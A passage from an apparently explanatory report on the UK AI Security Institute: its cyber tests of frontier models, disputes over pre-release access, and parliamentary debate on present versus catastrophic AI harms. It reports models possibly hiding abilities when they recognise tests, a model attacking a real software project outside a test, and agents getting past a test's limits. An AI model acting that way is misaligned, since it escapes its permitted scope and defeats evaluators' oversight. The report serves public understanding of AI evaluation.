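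Its most striking results concern cyberattacks. The Institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and the Institute later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the tasks become nearly three times as long in one year and eight times as long in two. At the second, they become nearly six times as long in one year and about 34 times as long in two.

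In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. In May a newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance: if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still have had at least six of the nine successes about 18 per cent of the time. The results are therefore strong evidence that such models could complete the attack, but only weak evidence that the model had improved.

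This second point matters more for an attacker, because someone who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success, three independent attempts would have a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company, however, a failed attempt might alert the security staff and make the next one harder.

A long chain of steps also helps explain why progress can seem sudden. The table shows how often a model would complete all 32 steps if each were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt.

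| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

A model that succeeds at nine steps out of ten will rarely complete the attack in this test, but with slightly better reliability at each step it would succeed more often than not. In real attempts a model can often go back and try something else, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it is a reason not to be too reassured by a low score on a long task.

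By December the Institute had a harder test, called Zero Energy, which simulated the network of a fictional company producing sensitive commercial research. Researchers had spent five months designing, building and securing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also solved it, and both models did original security research on their own initiative, which the Institute had not seen before.

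The Institute's mission is to minimise surprise, but it said that the speed of progress had surprised it. It is better for a government to learn of this progress from a simulation than from an attack on a hospital. The Institute added that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down. This is weaker than evidence that it will continue, but planners would be unwise to count on a pause.

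These abilities also spread beyond the companies that first develop them. The AI Security Institute compared closed models with leading open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Restricting a dangerous model to trusted customers may therefore give the rest of the world only about half a year to fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

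### What a test leaves open

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions or tools might have changed the result. The founding paper described this problem and made it a subject for research. For the same reason, the Institute described the December results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The description fits the models' abilities, since both solved the hardest test available and nobody found their limit. It does not show how they would perform against a well-run company. No team defended the simulated network, and human defenders might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. The models also ran without their usual safeguards, so the test measured what they could do for someone who had removed those safeguards. The models would be less helpful to an ordinary customer.

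A model that recognises a test may also be more obedient than it would be in use, or hide some of what it can do. The Institute is studying whether models do this. Until researchers can rule it out, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it appears, and the problem may grow as models get better at recognising tests.

Tests of models can themselves go wrong. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reported on joint work by the Institute and Anthropic on a July 2026 test in which a model tried to attack a real software project outside the simulation. The test was meant to measure ability, but it became evidence of how a model would use that ability, which is much harder to score.

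Harms to society are harder still to test for before a model's release. Bias and psychological harm depend on who uses a model and for what, so ministers expected the Institute to study them partly after release, using usage data and incident reports. The Institute is still working on gaps in its methods. According to Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, it published technical guidance in October 2026 on problems that arise while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

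### Access by agreement

The Institute can begin this work before a model's release only if the company agrees. The developers' promises to the Taskforce and at Bletchley were voluntary, and the founding paper said only that ministers would "seek" access for the Institute too. It set no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for withholding one.

In 2024 there were reports that some developers had released models without first giving the Institute access. The Commons science committee wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access. Naming them would have required no new law and would have let Parliament judge whether the companies were keeping their promise.

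Ministers have preferred not to disclose which models the Institute is testing. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given the Institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament. A company may have a legitimate reason to keep such tests quiet, such as hiding from rivals that a new model is nearly ready, but the government's silence also shields any company that refuses to cooperate.

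The Institute's relationships with some AI companies became closer. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's model Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords on 16 June that the Institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release.

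An American executive order published that month provided for US officials to preview certain powerful models before any other trusted partner, on a voluntary basis, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Ten days after the order, the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. It lifted those restrictions by the end of June, but it had shown that it could cut off access at very short notice.

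Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited group of approved partners, without first giving it to the Institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the Institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The *Financial Times* called it the first time any developer had withheld a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The broader claim is hard to reconcile with the reports of 2024. The *Financial Times* also reported that comparable American organisations had received the model, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

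Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He pointed out that the Institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This did not answer the concern about Mythos 5.1, because two models that are about equally capable overall may have quite different weaknesses.

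The reason became clearer later in September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the US government wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

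The White House had asked the companies to give the Institute access after American officials, not to exclude it permanently. In practice the difference may be small. If American officials finish their review just before a launch, British researchers have no time to test the model, and the company has no time to fix any problems they might have found.

The Trump administration dropped the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October, citing the *Telegraph*, and Narayan announced the same day that the Institute would keep its early access. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the interruption lasted 17 days. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last and said that a country relying on someone else's technology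 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

| Model | Access before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Parallel Parliament |
| Mythos (Anthropic), April 2026 | Yes | Westminster Brief |
| Fable (Anthropic), June 2026 | Yes | Westminster Brief |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic), September 2026 | No | IT Pro |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | Yes | Mint |

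### If a developer says no

If a developer refuses to share its next model with the Institute, the Institute has no legal power to demand the model, fine the company or delay the release. Its other options depend largely on how the company plans to release the model.

If the company sells the model to the public, researchers can test it afterwards as customers. They may find faults that the developer missed, but by then criminals can look for the same faults. Researchers also have to work with the safeguards in place, which makes it harder to learn what the model could do without them.

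The Institute depends least on a developer when the developer publishes a model's weights, because researchers can then download the model and test it as thoroughly as they like without further permission. But the developer cannot withdraw access from them or from anyone else, so if the tests show that the model is dangerous, it is too late to keep it out of circulation.

The hardest case is a restricted release such as Mythos 5.1, which the public could not buy and the Institute therefore could not test as a customer. Researchers can instead study an older version and estimate how far the new one has advanced. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency a similar option when it supplied the older Mythos 5. But such an estimate is least reliable when a model has improved unexpectedly, which is when the Institute would most want to test it.

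The Institute could also ask a foreign partner for its results. The founding paper envisaged governments sharing information in this way. If the partner is American, though, the US government, which asked the company to hold the model back, may have to approve the request.

Ministers can apply pressure where the Institute cannot. The *Telegraph* reported that Narayan had lobbied for the American reversal, and he partly credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a summit with King Charles. The episode shows that diplomacy can work, at least when the two governments are on good terms, but also that it can take a lot of effort to recover something the companies had promised in 2023.

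An easier option would be for a minister to name the company publicly and explain what the Institute had been unable to check. Customers such as banks and hospitals might then question the company themselves. This would have most effect on a company that cared about its reputation for safety, and little on one whose own government had told it not to cooperate. Only legislation could oblige a company to comply with the request.

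Companies still have reasons to agree to testing. They get skilled testers with access to secret information, and a chance to fix faults before anyone exploits them. They can also tell customers and regulators that an independent body has examined the model.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the Institute needs the companies' permission to test their models, so it may hesitate to criticise them. Its published findings do not suggest that it has been lenient. It has publicised serious gaps in the companies' safeguards and investigated a model's misbehaviour jointly with the firm that made it. But outsiders cannot know whether its unpublished reports are equally frank, or whether it ever avoids a question to keep its access.

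Parliament has also had trouble getting answers. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to press for a meeting it had requested in July. The Institute had taken almost two months to confirm the request.

### Staff, money and a new department

In May 2026 the Institute had roughly 100 employees, drawn from universities, technology companies and the intelligence agencies. Staff below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, which is very high for a civil servant, but many had turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count recruiting such people among the Institute's main successes and call its technical staff its most critical asset.

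People also move between government and the companies. Clifford, who advised on the Taskforce at its start, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA. In September 2026 Onwurah asked ministers what assessment they had made of the conflict of interest before agreeing to the arrangement. Clifford's case did not involve the Institute directly, but the companies, research funders and the Institute all draw on the same small group of experts. A government that refused to hire anyone with ties to the industry would struggle to find people who understood it.

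In 2023 ministers promised to fund the Institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. By May 2026 the government's backing came to £360 million (about $480 million).

The American counterpart has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, by November 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026), the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press put its budget at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, or £60 million at the exchange rate above, so the £360 million is presumably a total for several years.

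On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government announced that it would redistribute the science department's functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for the Institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Press reports that Burnham had abolished the science department were therefore right in substance, though at the end of November the Institute's website still described the Institute as part of that department. By then the Institute's directors were de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that month.

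The move brings the Institute closer to the prime minister, which should help when a warning is urgent. It does not separate testing AI from promoting it, because the Cabinet Office is now also responsible for getting the civil service to adopt AI. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Clifford called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Institute has about 100 specialists, most of whom could earn far more elsewhere, and it would struggle if many of them left.

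The American body is much smaller and less well funded than the British institute, but the leading developers are American companies, and the US government can restrict whom they supply. In September 2026, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt the British institute's access to their newest models.

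## Present harm and future catastrophe: the dispute in the committees of 2023 and 2024

While ministers were turning the Taskforce into the Institute, two parliamentary committees asked whether the government was worrying about the right dangers. Members of both accepted that AI was already doing harm and might one day do far more. The dispute was over how much weight to give a possible catastrophe compared with the harm already being done.

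### The Commons committee's twelve challenges

The House of Commons inquiry opened in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023. It listed twelve challenges that any system for governing AI would have to meet. The MPs had ChatGPT write the opening paragraph, and took the result as a sign that AI was not yet a perfect substitute for the usual way of doing things.

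The committee's list of twelve challenges begins with bias, privacy and misrepresentation, and ends with the "existential challenge". On this last one, the committee said that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that if this is possible, governance has to protect national security. The MPs told the government to deal with all twelve, so the order may not reflect their importance. But the reference to national security narrows the subject. A government can draw on long experience of similar work to defend the country against a terrorist who uses AI, though it has much less idea how to defend against a system that nobody controls.

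The written evidence that the committee cited here was mostly about weapons. Jess Whittlestone of the think tank CLTR and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, described how AI could help someone develop new biological or chemical weapons, accidentally escalate a conflict, or undermine nuclear deterrence. Michael Osborne, an Oxford machine learning researcher, thought the predictions of extinction could come true, although he told MPs that existing models were "very far from human-level intelligence". He suggested the international controls on nuclear weapons as a model.

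His colleague Michael Cohen asked MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would in fact kill everyone. If all governments understood what it did, he said, there would be no race to reach it. But a government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated, or that it could make the button safe before its rivals arrived, still has a reason to race. The committee acknowledged that a shared understanding and corresponding inspections would be hard to achieve.

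The committee quoted newsletter remarks by two sceptics, neither of them a witness. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, said that talk of AGI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for any other discussion. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, suggested that if something sounds like bad science fiction, maybe it is.

Heaven's remark is a fair warning against credulity but reveals little about what AI can do. Pineau's complaint that one danger was crowding out the others is more substantial, because it could be true even if AGI were dangerous. It became the main objection to the government's policy.

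The MPs urged readers not to think of AI as magic, or as something that creates sentient machines "capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Three years later, OpenAI's agents got past the limits of a test. The incident was not evidence of sentience, but it made the remark about independent decisions look dated.

### What had changed by May 2024

The government replied to the interim report on 16 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. In February 2024, Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, welcomed further details of how ministers meant to regulate AI. The committee then had to finish its work quickly because a general election was coming. Its 2024 report, also titled *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, kept all twelve challenges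 and offered a provisional answer to each.

| Challenge | The problem, August 2023 | The committee's answer, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate unacceptable biases | Developers and users must reduce bias, not merely admit it |
| Privacy | AI can identify people and use their data in unwelcome ways | Privacy rules must keep up with AI |
| Misrepresentation | People can fake someone's words or behaviour | Hold them to account, along with those who let it pass |
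| Access to data | Few organisations hold enough data | Access and responsible management are essential to competition |
| Access to compute | Few organisations have enough computing power | Widen access |
| Black box | Some models cannot explain their results | Accept this and check the results |
| Open source | Open code may help innovation, closed code may make harms easier to regulate | Ask whether the market is diverse and competitive |
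| Copyright | Models use other people's work | Government should broker a licensing scheme |
| Liability | It is unclear who should pay for harm | Government and regulators should help to decide, as well as the courts |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Rely mainly on education |
| International coordination | Countries must develop rules together | A global regime may be neither realistic nor desirable |
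| Existential | Some people think AI threatens human life | Do not ignore this, but concentrate on the here and now |

The committee's answer on existential risk was a sensible compromise, as far as it went. It did not dismiss the danger as unreal, which the Lords had nearly done in 2018. But it had lost some faith in the remedy Osborne and Cohen proposed, a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, because this would need much of the global regime that the MPs now doubted.

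The committee had changed its emphasis on opaque models. Its interim report quoted Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, who called it "a counsel of despair" to assume that future systems would be black boxes. It later advised the government to accept that some would be, and to test their outputs. Such testing would help to expose a lender whose program turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group, but would be less use to an applicant who wants to know why the program turned her down. It is also a weak safeguard against a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

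The MPs had become less insistent on new law. In 2023 they wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session, but in 2024 they asked only that the next government be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments and regulators' existing powers proved insufficient. They were firmer about funding, calling the £10 million ministers had announced to help regulators deal with AI "clearly insufficient". They also said that reports of the Institute being refused access were a major concern, if true. A Labour government replied in January 2025.

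### How the Lords graded the risks

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, between the two Commons reports. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, chaired the inquiry, which took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and considered the next three years. The peers found little consistency in how people described the risks, so they borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register.

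| Level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | £10 billion or more | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Significant | Billions of pounds | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,000 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | Up to 200 | Up to 400 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | Up to 40 | Up to 80 |
| Minor | Millions | Up to 8 | Up to 17 |

The committee cited two figures that illustrate the scale. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which disrupted nearly a third of NHS trusts, cost £92 million and would count as limited. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, and those deaths together would count as moderate.

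The peers listed cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation as the most immediate security risks, and expected them to be minor to moderate. In each case they thought language models would at first make existing crimes easier and cheaper, without creating new kinds of danger. Lyric Jain, who ran a company that counters disinformation, estimated that the Russian campaign around the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million. He said a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

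The scale works better for some of these risks than for others. The committee's worst case for disinformation was a long dispute over whether an election result was valid, and its worst case for abuse images was that the police could no longer cope. Neither outcome has an obvious death toll. The peers discussed bias and data protection separately and did not grade them, although they noted that a medical system that misdiagnosed patients from minority groups could lead to deaths. A minister who compared risks by grade therefore could not have weighed a catastrophe against the harm to someone refused a job by a biased program.

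The committee was inconsistent about what counted as catastrophic. At one point it defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion, but in its conclusion it referred to thousands of deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage. An attack that caused £12 billion in damage and killed nobody would meet the first definition but not the second. The committee used the second definition in its clearest forecast, which was that a catastrophe was not likely within three years but could not be ruled out. It made no forecast for a disaster in the "significant" band, between its near-term risks and its catastrophes.

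The peers considered three ways a model could cause a catastrophe. It might help someone release a biological or chemical agent, become a powerful tool for cyberattacks, or fail suddenly after an operator connected it to the water or electricity supply. The peers treated the spread of open models as a separate problem, and thought banning them would be disproportionate and probably ineffective.

Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that officials knew what warning signs to look for in a pandemic but had no such list for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the Institute to describe the likely routes and warning signs as an immediate priority. Without agreed warning signs, the committee's own forecast of "not likely" was a summary of what witnesses believed, which is a reason to treat it with care.

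John McDermid, who studies safety-critical systems at York, compared AI with aviation, where engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. When a failure disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, engineers traced it within 45 minutes. He did not think anyone could yet analyse a language model in this way. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, doubted that developers could solve the hardest problems by adding safeguards to a finished model. He said developers were trying "to make AI systems safe as opposed to trying to make safe AI systems".

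The peers treated existential risk as a separate category. In their scenario, governments and companies gave very capable AI a growing role in important systems, for political, economic or military advantage, until people lost control. The peers judged that this was almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten, and they called concerns about it exaggerated.

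Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Russell said they were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". They could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would probably need to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to solve this.

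"Highly likely not" could cover a wide range of probabilities, and the committee gave no number. Someone who was 90 per cent sure might well use those words, yet a one-in-ten chance of losing control of the future within a decade would be among the most urgent problems any government faced. The committee presumably meant a much smaller figure, because it also described the likelihood as a "remote chance". Even so, the exact wording matters more here than it would for a moderate risk.

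### The forecasts and the record

The committee's three years end in February 2027, so most of its shorter forecasts can be compared with events.

| Forecast or hope, February 2024 | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models far better than those of the day are possible within three years | They arrived, most clearly in cybersecurity |
| Open models are unlikely to overtake the best closed ones | Correct so far, though the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed |
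| AI will at first make existing crimes easier, without qualitatively new risks | A fair description of 2024, but by 2026 models could attack a simulated company network unaided |
| A catastrophe is not likely | None is known to have happened in Britain |
| An existential disaster is almost certain not to happen | None has happened |
| Concern about existential risk will, the peers hoped, decline | In January 2026 the Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence |

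Nearly three years without a catastrophe is weak evidence of how likely one was. If the chance of one within three years had been 1 per cent, Britain would have had a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it, and even if the risk had been 10 per cent, the chance of avoiding it would have been 90 per cent. The forecast about existential disaster is even harder to judge by results, because if the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to record that the forecast was wrong.

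The committee was less successful at anticipating what models would be able to do. Chris Anley, of the security firm NCC Group, had told it that language models made hackers more efficient but had not brought a game-changing leap. The peers did warn that such a leap was possible, and their description of a destructive cyber tool included software that could carry out sophisticated attacks semi-autonomously. By December 2026 two OpenAI models had broken through the Institute's hardest simulated network without help. Models now had some of the capabilities the committee had associated with catastrophe, and whether these lead to a disaster depends on who uses them and how good the defences are.

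Something similar applies to the ability Russell said was missing. A model that can finish the Institute's 32-step attack can carry out a fairly long plan, but it has not shown that it could keep to one for months while people tried to stop it. One reason for confidence in the committee's ten-year forecast, which runs until 2034, is now weaker.

The report's most accurate warning was that it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies, and the peers therefore wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models. The weakness of voluntary commitments became clear in September 2026, when the Institute lost access to new American models.

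### Had policy leaned too far towards safety?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had shifted "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It cited the Taskforce's change of purpose and the loss of two sources of advice. In July 2023 ministers disbanded the AI Council, which had advised them on spreading the use of AI, and in September they disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

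Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told peers that the government had pivoted into "the tunnel of safety and security risks" and was neglecting other parts of its national strategy, such as skills and help for industries that AI would disrupt. McLean replied that the work was still balanced even if the rhetoric had changed. The committee found some evidence of this balance, including research funding and a £400,000 competition on fairness. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, admitted that the government's tone had veered between innovation and risk. He said ministers had disbanded the two advisory bodies to be more agile, not because they had lost interest in responsible innovation. Hogarth argued that national security was urgent and that the government should deal with it before turning to the opportunities.

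Peers also worried that companies might capture the regulators. Developers with closed models could use talk of catastrophe to win rules that kept out smaller rivals. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which would gain from lighter rules on new companies, warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims. The committee recognised that some organisations might benefit from exaggerating the risks and others from playing them down. It recommended that officials invite outside criticism of their policies and publish proposed technical standards for consultation.

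The committee wanted faster action on bias, fraud and abuse images, but much of the "rebalancing" it proposed was commercial: more computing power, help for university start-ups, and perhaps a language model for the government's own use. Someone campaigning against biased algorithms could agree that policy had gone too far towards safety and still find that the peers wanted much of the attention to go to business. The government had changed by the time the House of Lords held its debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), on 21 November 2024.

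### The displacement argument

Pineau's complaint and Hall's are both versions of an argument that critics often make about AI policy:

1. A government has limited attention and money.
2. In 2023 the British government spent them on remote dangers.
3. Therefore present harms went unaddressed.

The conclusion does not follow without the further assumption that ministers would otherwise have spent the time and money on present harms.

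Present harm and future catastrophe do compete for attention and expertise. Only a few ministers and officials work on AI, skilled staff are scarce, and Parliament has little time for new laws. Money is more flexible, since the Treasury can create a budget for a new concern without taking it from an old one. The fear of catastrophe may even have brought in money that a plan to help the equality regulator would never have attracted.

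In support of the second premise, people can cite the £100 million for the Taskforce and the £10 million for existing regulators. The tenfold difference is some indication of the government's enthusiasm, but the comparison omits a lot of relevant information.

The £100 million was at first for computing infrastructure and the use of AI in public services as well as safety. Ministers then allotted £100 million to the Institute over two financial years, as part of about £400 million by the end of the decade. Its budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, of which 86.6 per cent was capital, leaving about £4.8 million for salaries and other running costs. Most of the money bought things like computers, but a regulator investigating a biased recruitment tool would have more need of investigators and lawyers.

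The £10 million was an addition to what regulators already had. Britain has about 90 regulators, so an equal split would have given each roughly £110,000, perhaps enough to employ one or two specialists for a year. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already employed 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, and the Financial Conduct Authority had at least 75 data scientists. The most serious gap was at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law. It had no such specialists and little money to hire the ones it wanted, so one of the regulators most concerned with bias had almost no means of examining a program.

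Both sums were also small compared with the £1.4 billion that ministers announced in 2023 for supercomputers and research computing. If money for present harms had to come from the AI budget, it could have come from this larger sum instead of the safety programme. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee instead compared the £10 million with the British revenues of the leading AI developers.

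Not all of the Taskforce's work was about remote dangers. Its early priorities included cyberattacks, which were also first on the Lords' list of immediate security risks. Critics do not always distinguish between the things "remote" can mean: distant in time, unlikely, or unproven. A biological attack, for example, could be unlikely and still happen next year. Loss of control fits the word "remote" better, but it was only one of the Institute's four areas of work.

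The evidence that present harms were neglected is stronger. In March 2023 the government had promised central teams to support and coordinate regulators. When peers questioned regulators that November, Ofcom's representative still did not know what form the support would take. In the same eight months ministers had organised an international summit and founded an institute, so they could evidently move quickly when they wanted to. The committee also asked whether ministers were expanding their work against AI-enabled crime and disinformation, and they declined to give details.

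It is hard to show that concern about catastrophe kept ministers from acting on present harms such as bias. Ministers had already refused to give their principles legal force in March 2023, before they turned to frontier safety. In 2018 the Lords had put present harms first and set superintelligence aside, and the government took up few of the stronger remedies available, such as a ban on opaque systems in sensitive areas. If concern about catastrophe had been the obstacle, ministers should have done more about bias in the years when hardly any of them were thinking about catastrophe. A general reluctance to regulate explains both the earlier neglect and the lack of binding rules on frontier models.

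The argument that concern about future catastrophe displaced work on present harm is therefore more convincing about attention than about money. The summit probably delayed more routine work to support regulators. But cancelling it would not by itself have given the equality regulator a data scientist, or given a claimant the right to challenge a decision made by a program.

### When the same tests help, and when they do not

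People who worry about catastrophe often reply that the two causes need much the same things, and there is much truth in this. A test of whether a model can break into a company network is useful both to a small firm that criminals might soon rob and to planners who fear an attack on the electricity grid. Research into why a model gives a particular answer could help a patient who suspects bias and an engineer who suspects deception. Both causes would also benefit from a regulator with the power to inspect models, and from officials who understand what they find.

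The AI Safety Institute was shared between the two concerns, but it still had to choose what to work on first. A civil servant told the Lords that it would study harms to society and involve professional ethicists, and the peers asked for ethicists and social scientists among its advisers. By May 2026 bias was not among its main concerns. Its work on cyberattacks and manipulation dealt with harms that affect people now, but the Institute would have done little for a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment program.

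Tests for catastrophe give almost no help in assessing police facial recognition. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined it as a question of bias and privacy. The software measures the faces of passers-by, compares them with a list of wanted people and scores each pair for similarity. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts an officer. With a lower threshold, the police find more wanted people but also stop more innocent ones.

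The National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software. Tony Mansfield, one of its scientists, told MPs that the software was biased against black men and women at low thresholds, but he believed the police had not been using settings that low. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said the difference was statistically significant at thresholds below 0.6, and that it had documents showing the force had often used lower ones, down to 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. Lindsey Chiswick, the force's director of intelligence, said that in six deployments in 2023 the system had given four correct alerts and no false ones, and had led to two arrests.

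No false alerts is a good result, but its value depends on how many people of each group the cameras scanned. If they scanned 2,000 black passers-by and the system wrongly picked out an average of one in 700, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing no false alerts among them. Six deployments may be too few to reveal a bias that would matter over hundreds.

None of this requires a frontier model, and, as with the benefits program, a test for dangerous capabilities would not find the fault. Protecting innocent passers-by takes a careful comparison of error rates, a limit on how low the police may set the threshold, and someone with the power to enforce it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told MPs that without a comprehensive set of rules, nothing guaranteed that police systems would be accurate enough or used proportionately.

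## From safety to security: the Institute's change of name in 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Bias had until then been on the Institute's list of subjects to study, but his department said the renamed body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the Institute's work would not change. Whether both statements can be true depends partly on what the government had meant by "safety" and "security".

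### Two overlapping words

In ordinary English, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from people who intend harm. In 2023, ministers used a broader definition of AI safety that covered both accidental and deliberate harm, so it included protection against criminals and hostile states. In the Institute's founding paper, the government wrote that "both AI safety and security" were in scope.

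By 2025 ministers were using "security" to mean protection against crime, hostile states and weapons. Their examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* pointed out that harms like these have a clear perpetrator, which harm from biased software usually lacks. It added that Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.

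### The Action Plan and the Paris summit

A month before the renaming, Kyle was still praising Britain's leadership on "AI safety" in the foreword to a plan he had commissioned from Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who had advised on the Taskforce. In *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published on 13 January, Clifford (2025) urged the government to be "on the side of innovators". He wanted Britain to have at least 20 times as much public computing power for AI research by 2030, and to have companies at the frontier. He cited an estimate that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

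Clifford recommended expanding the Institute rather than treating it as an obstacle to growth, and described its success as a growing source of British influence abroad. He also wanted more money for existing regulators to learn about AI. If they still did too little to promote AI, he suggested that ministers consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license trials of AI products that overrode the regulators' rules. The UK government's response to Clifford, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), accepted the recommendation on the Institute and promised to settle its funding in the coming spending reviews.

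Donald Trump returned to the White House a week later and began to undo Joe Biden's orders on AI safety, as Thian noted in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. On 11 February his vice president, JD Vance, told an international AI summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry and that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship". According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement promising an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI, but Britain and the United States did not.

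The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a peer that July, repeated this explanation almost word for word and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

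This was a rather weak reason for refusing to sign. A vague declaration would not have stopped Britain from doing more about national security, and the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had promoted in 2023, was not very specific either. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

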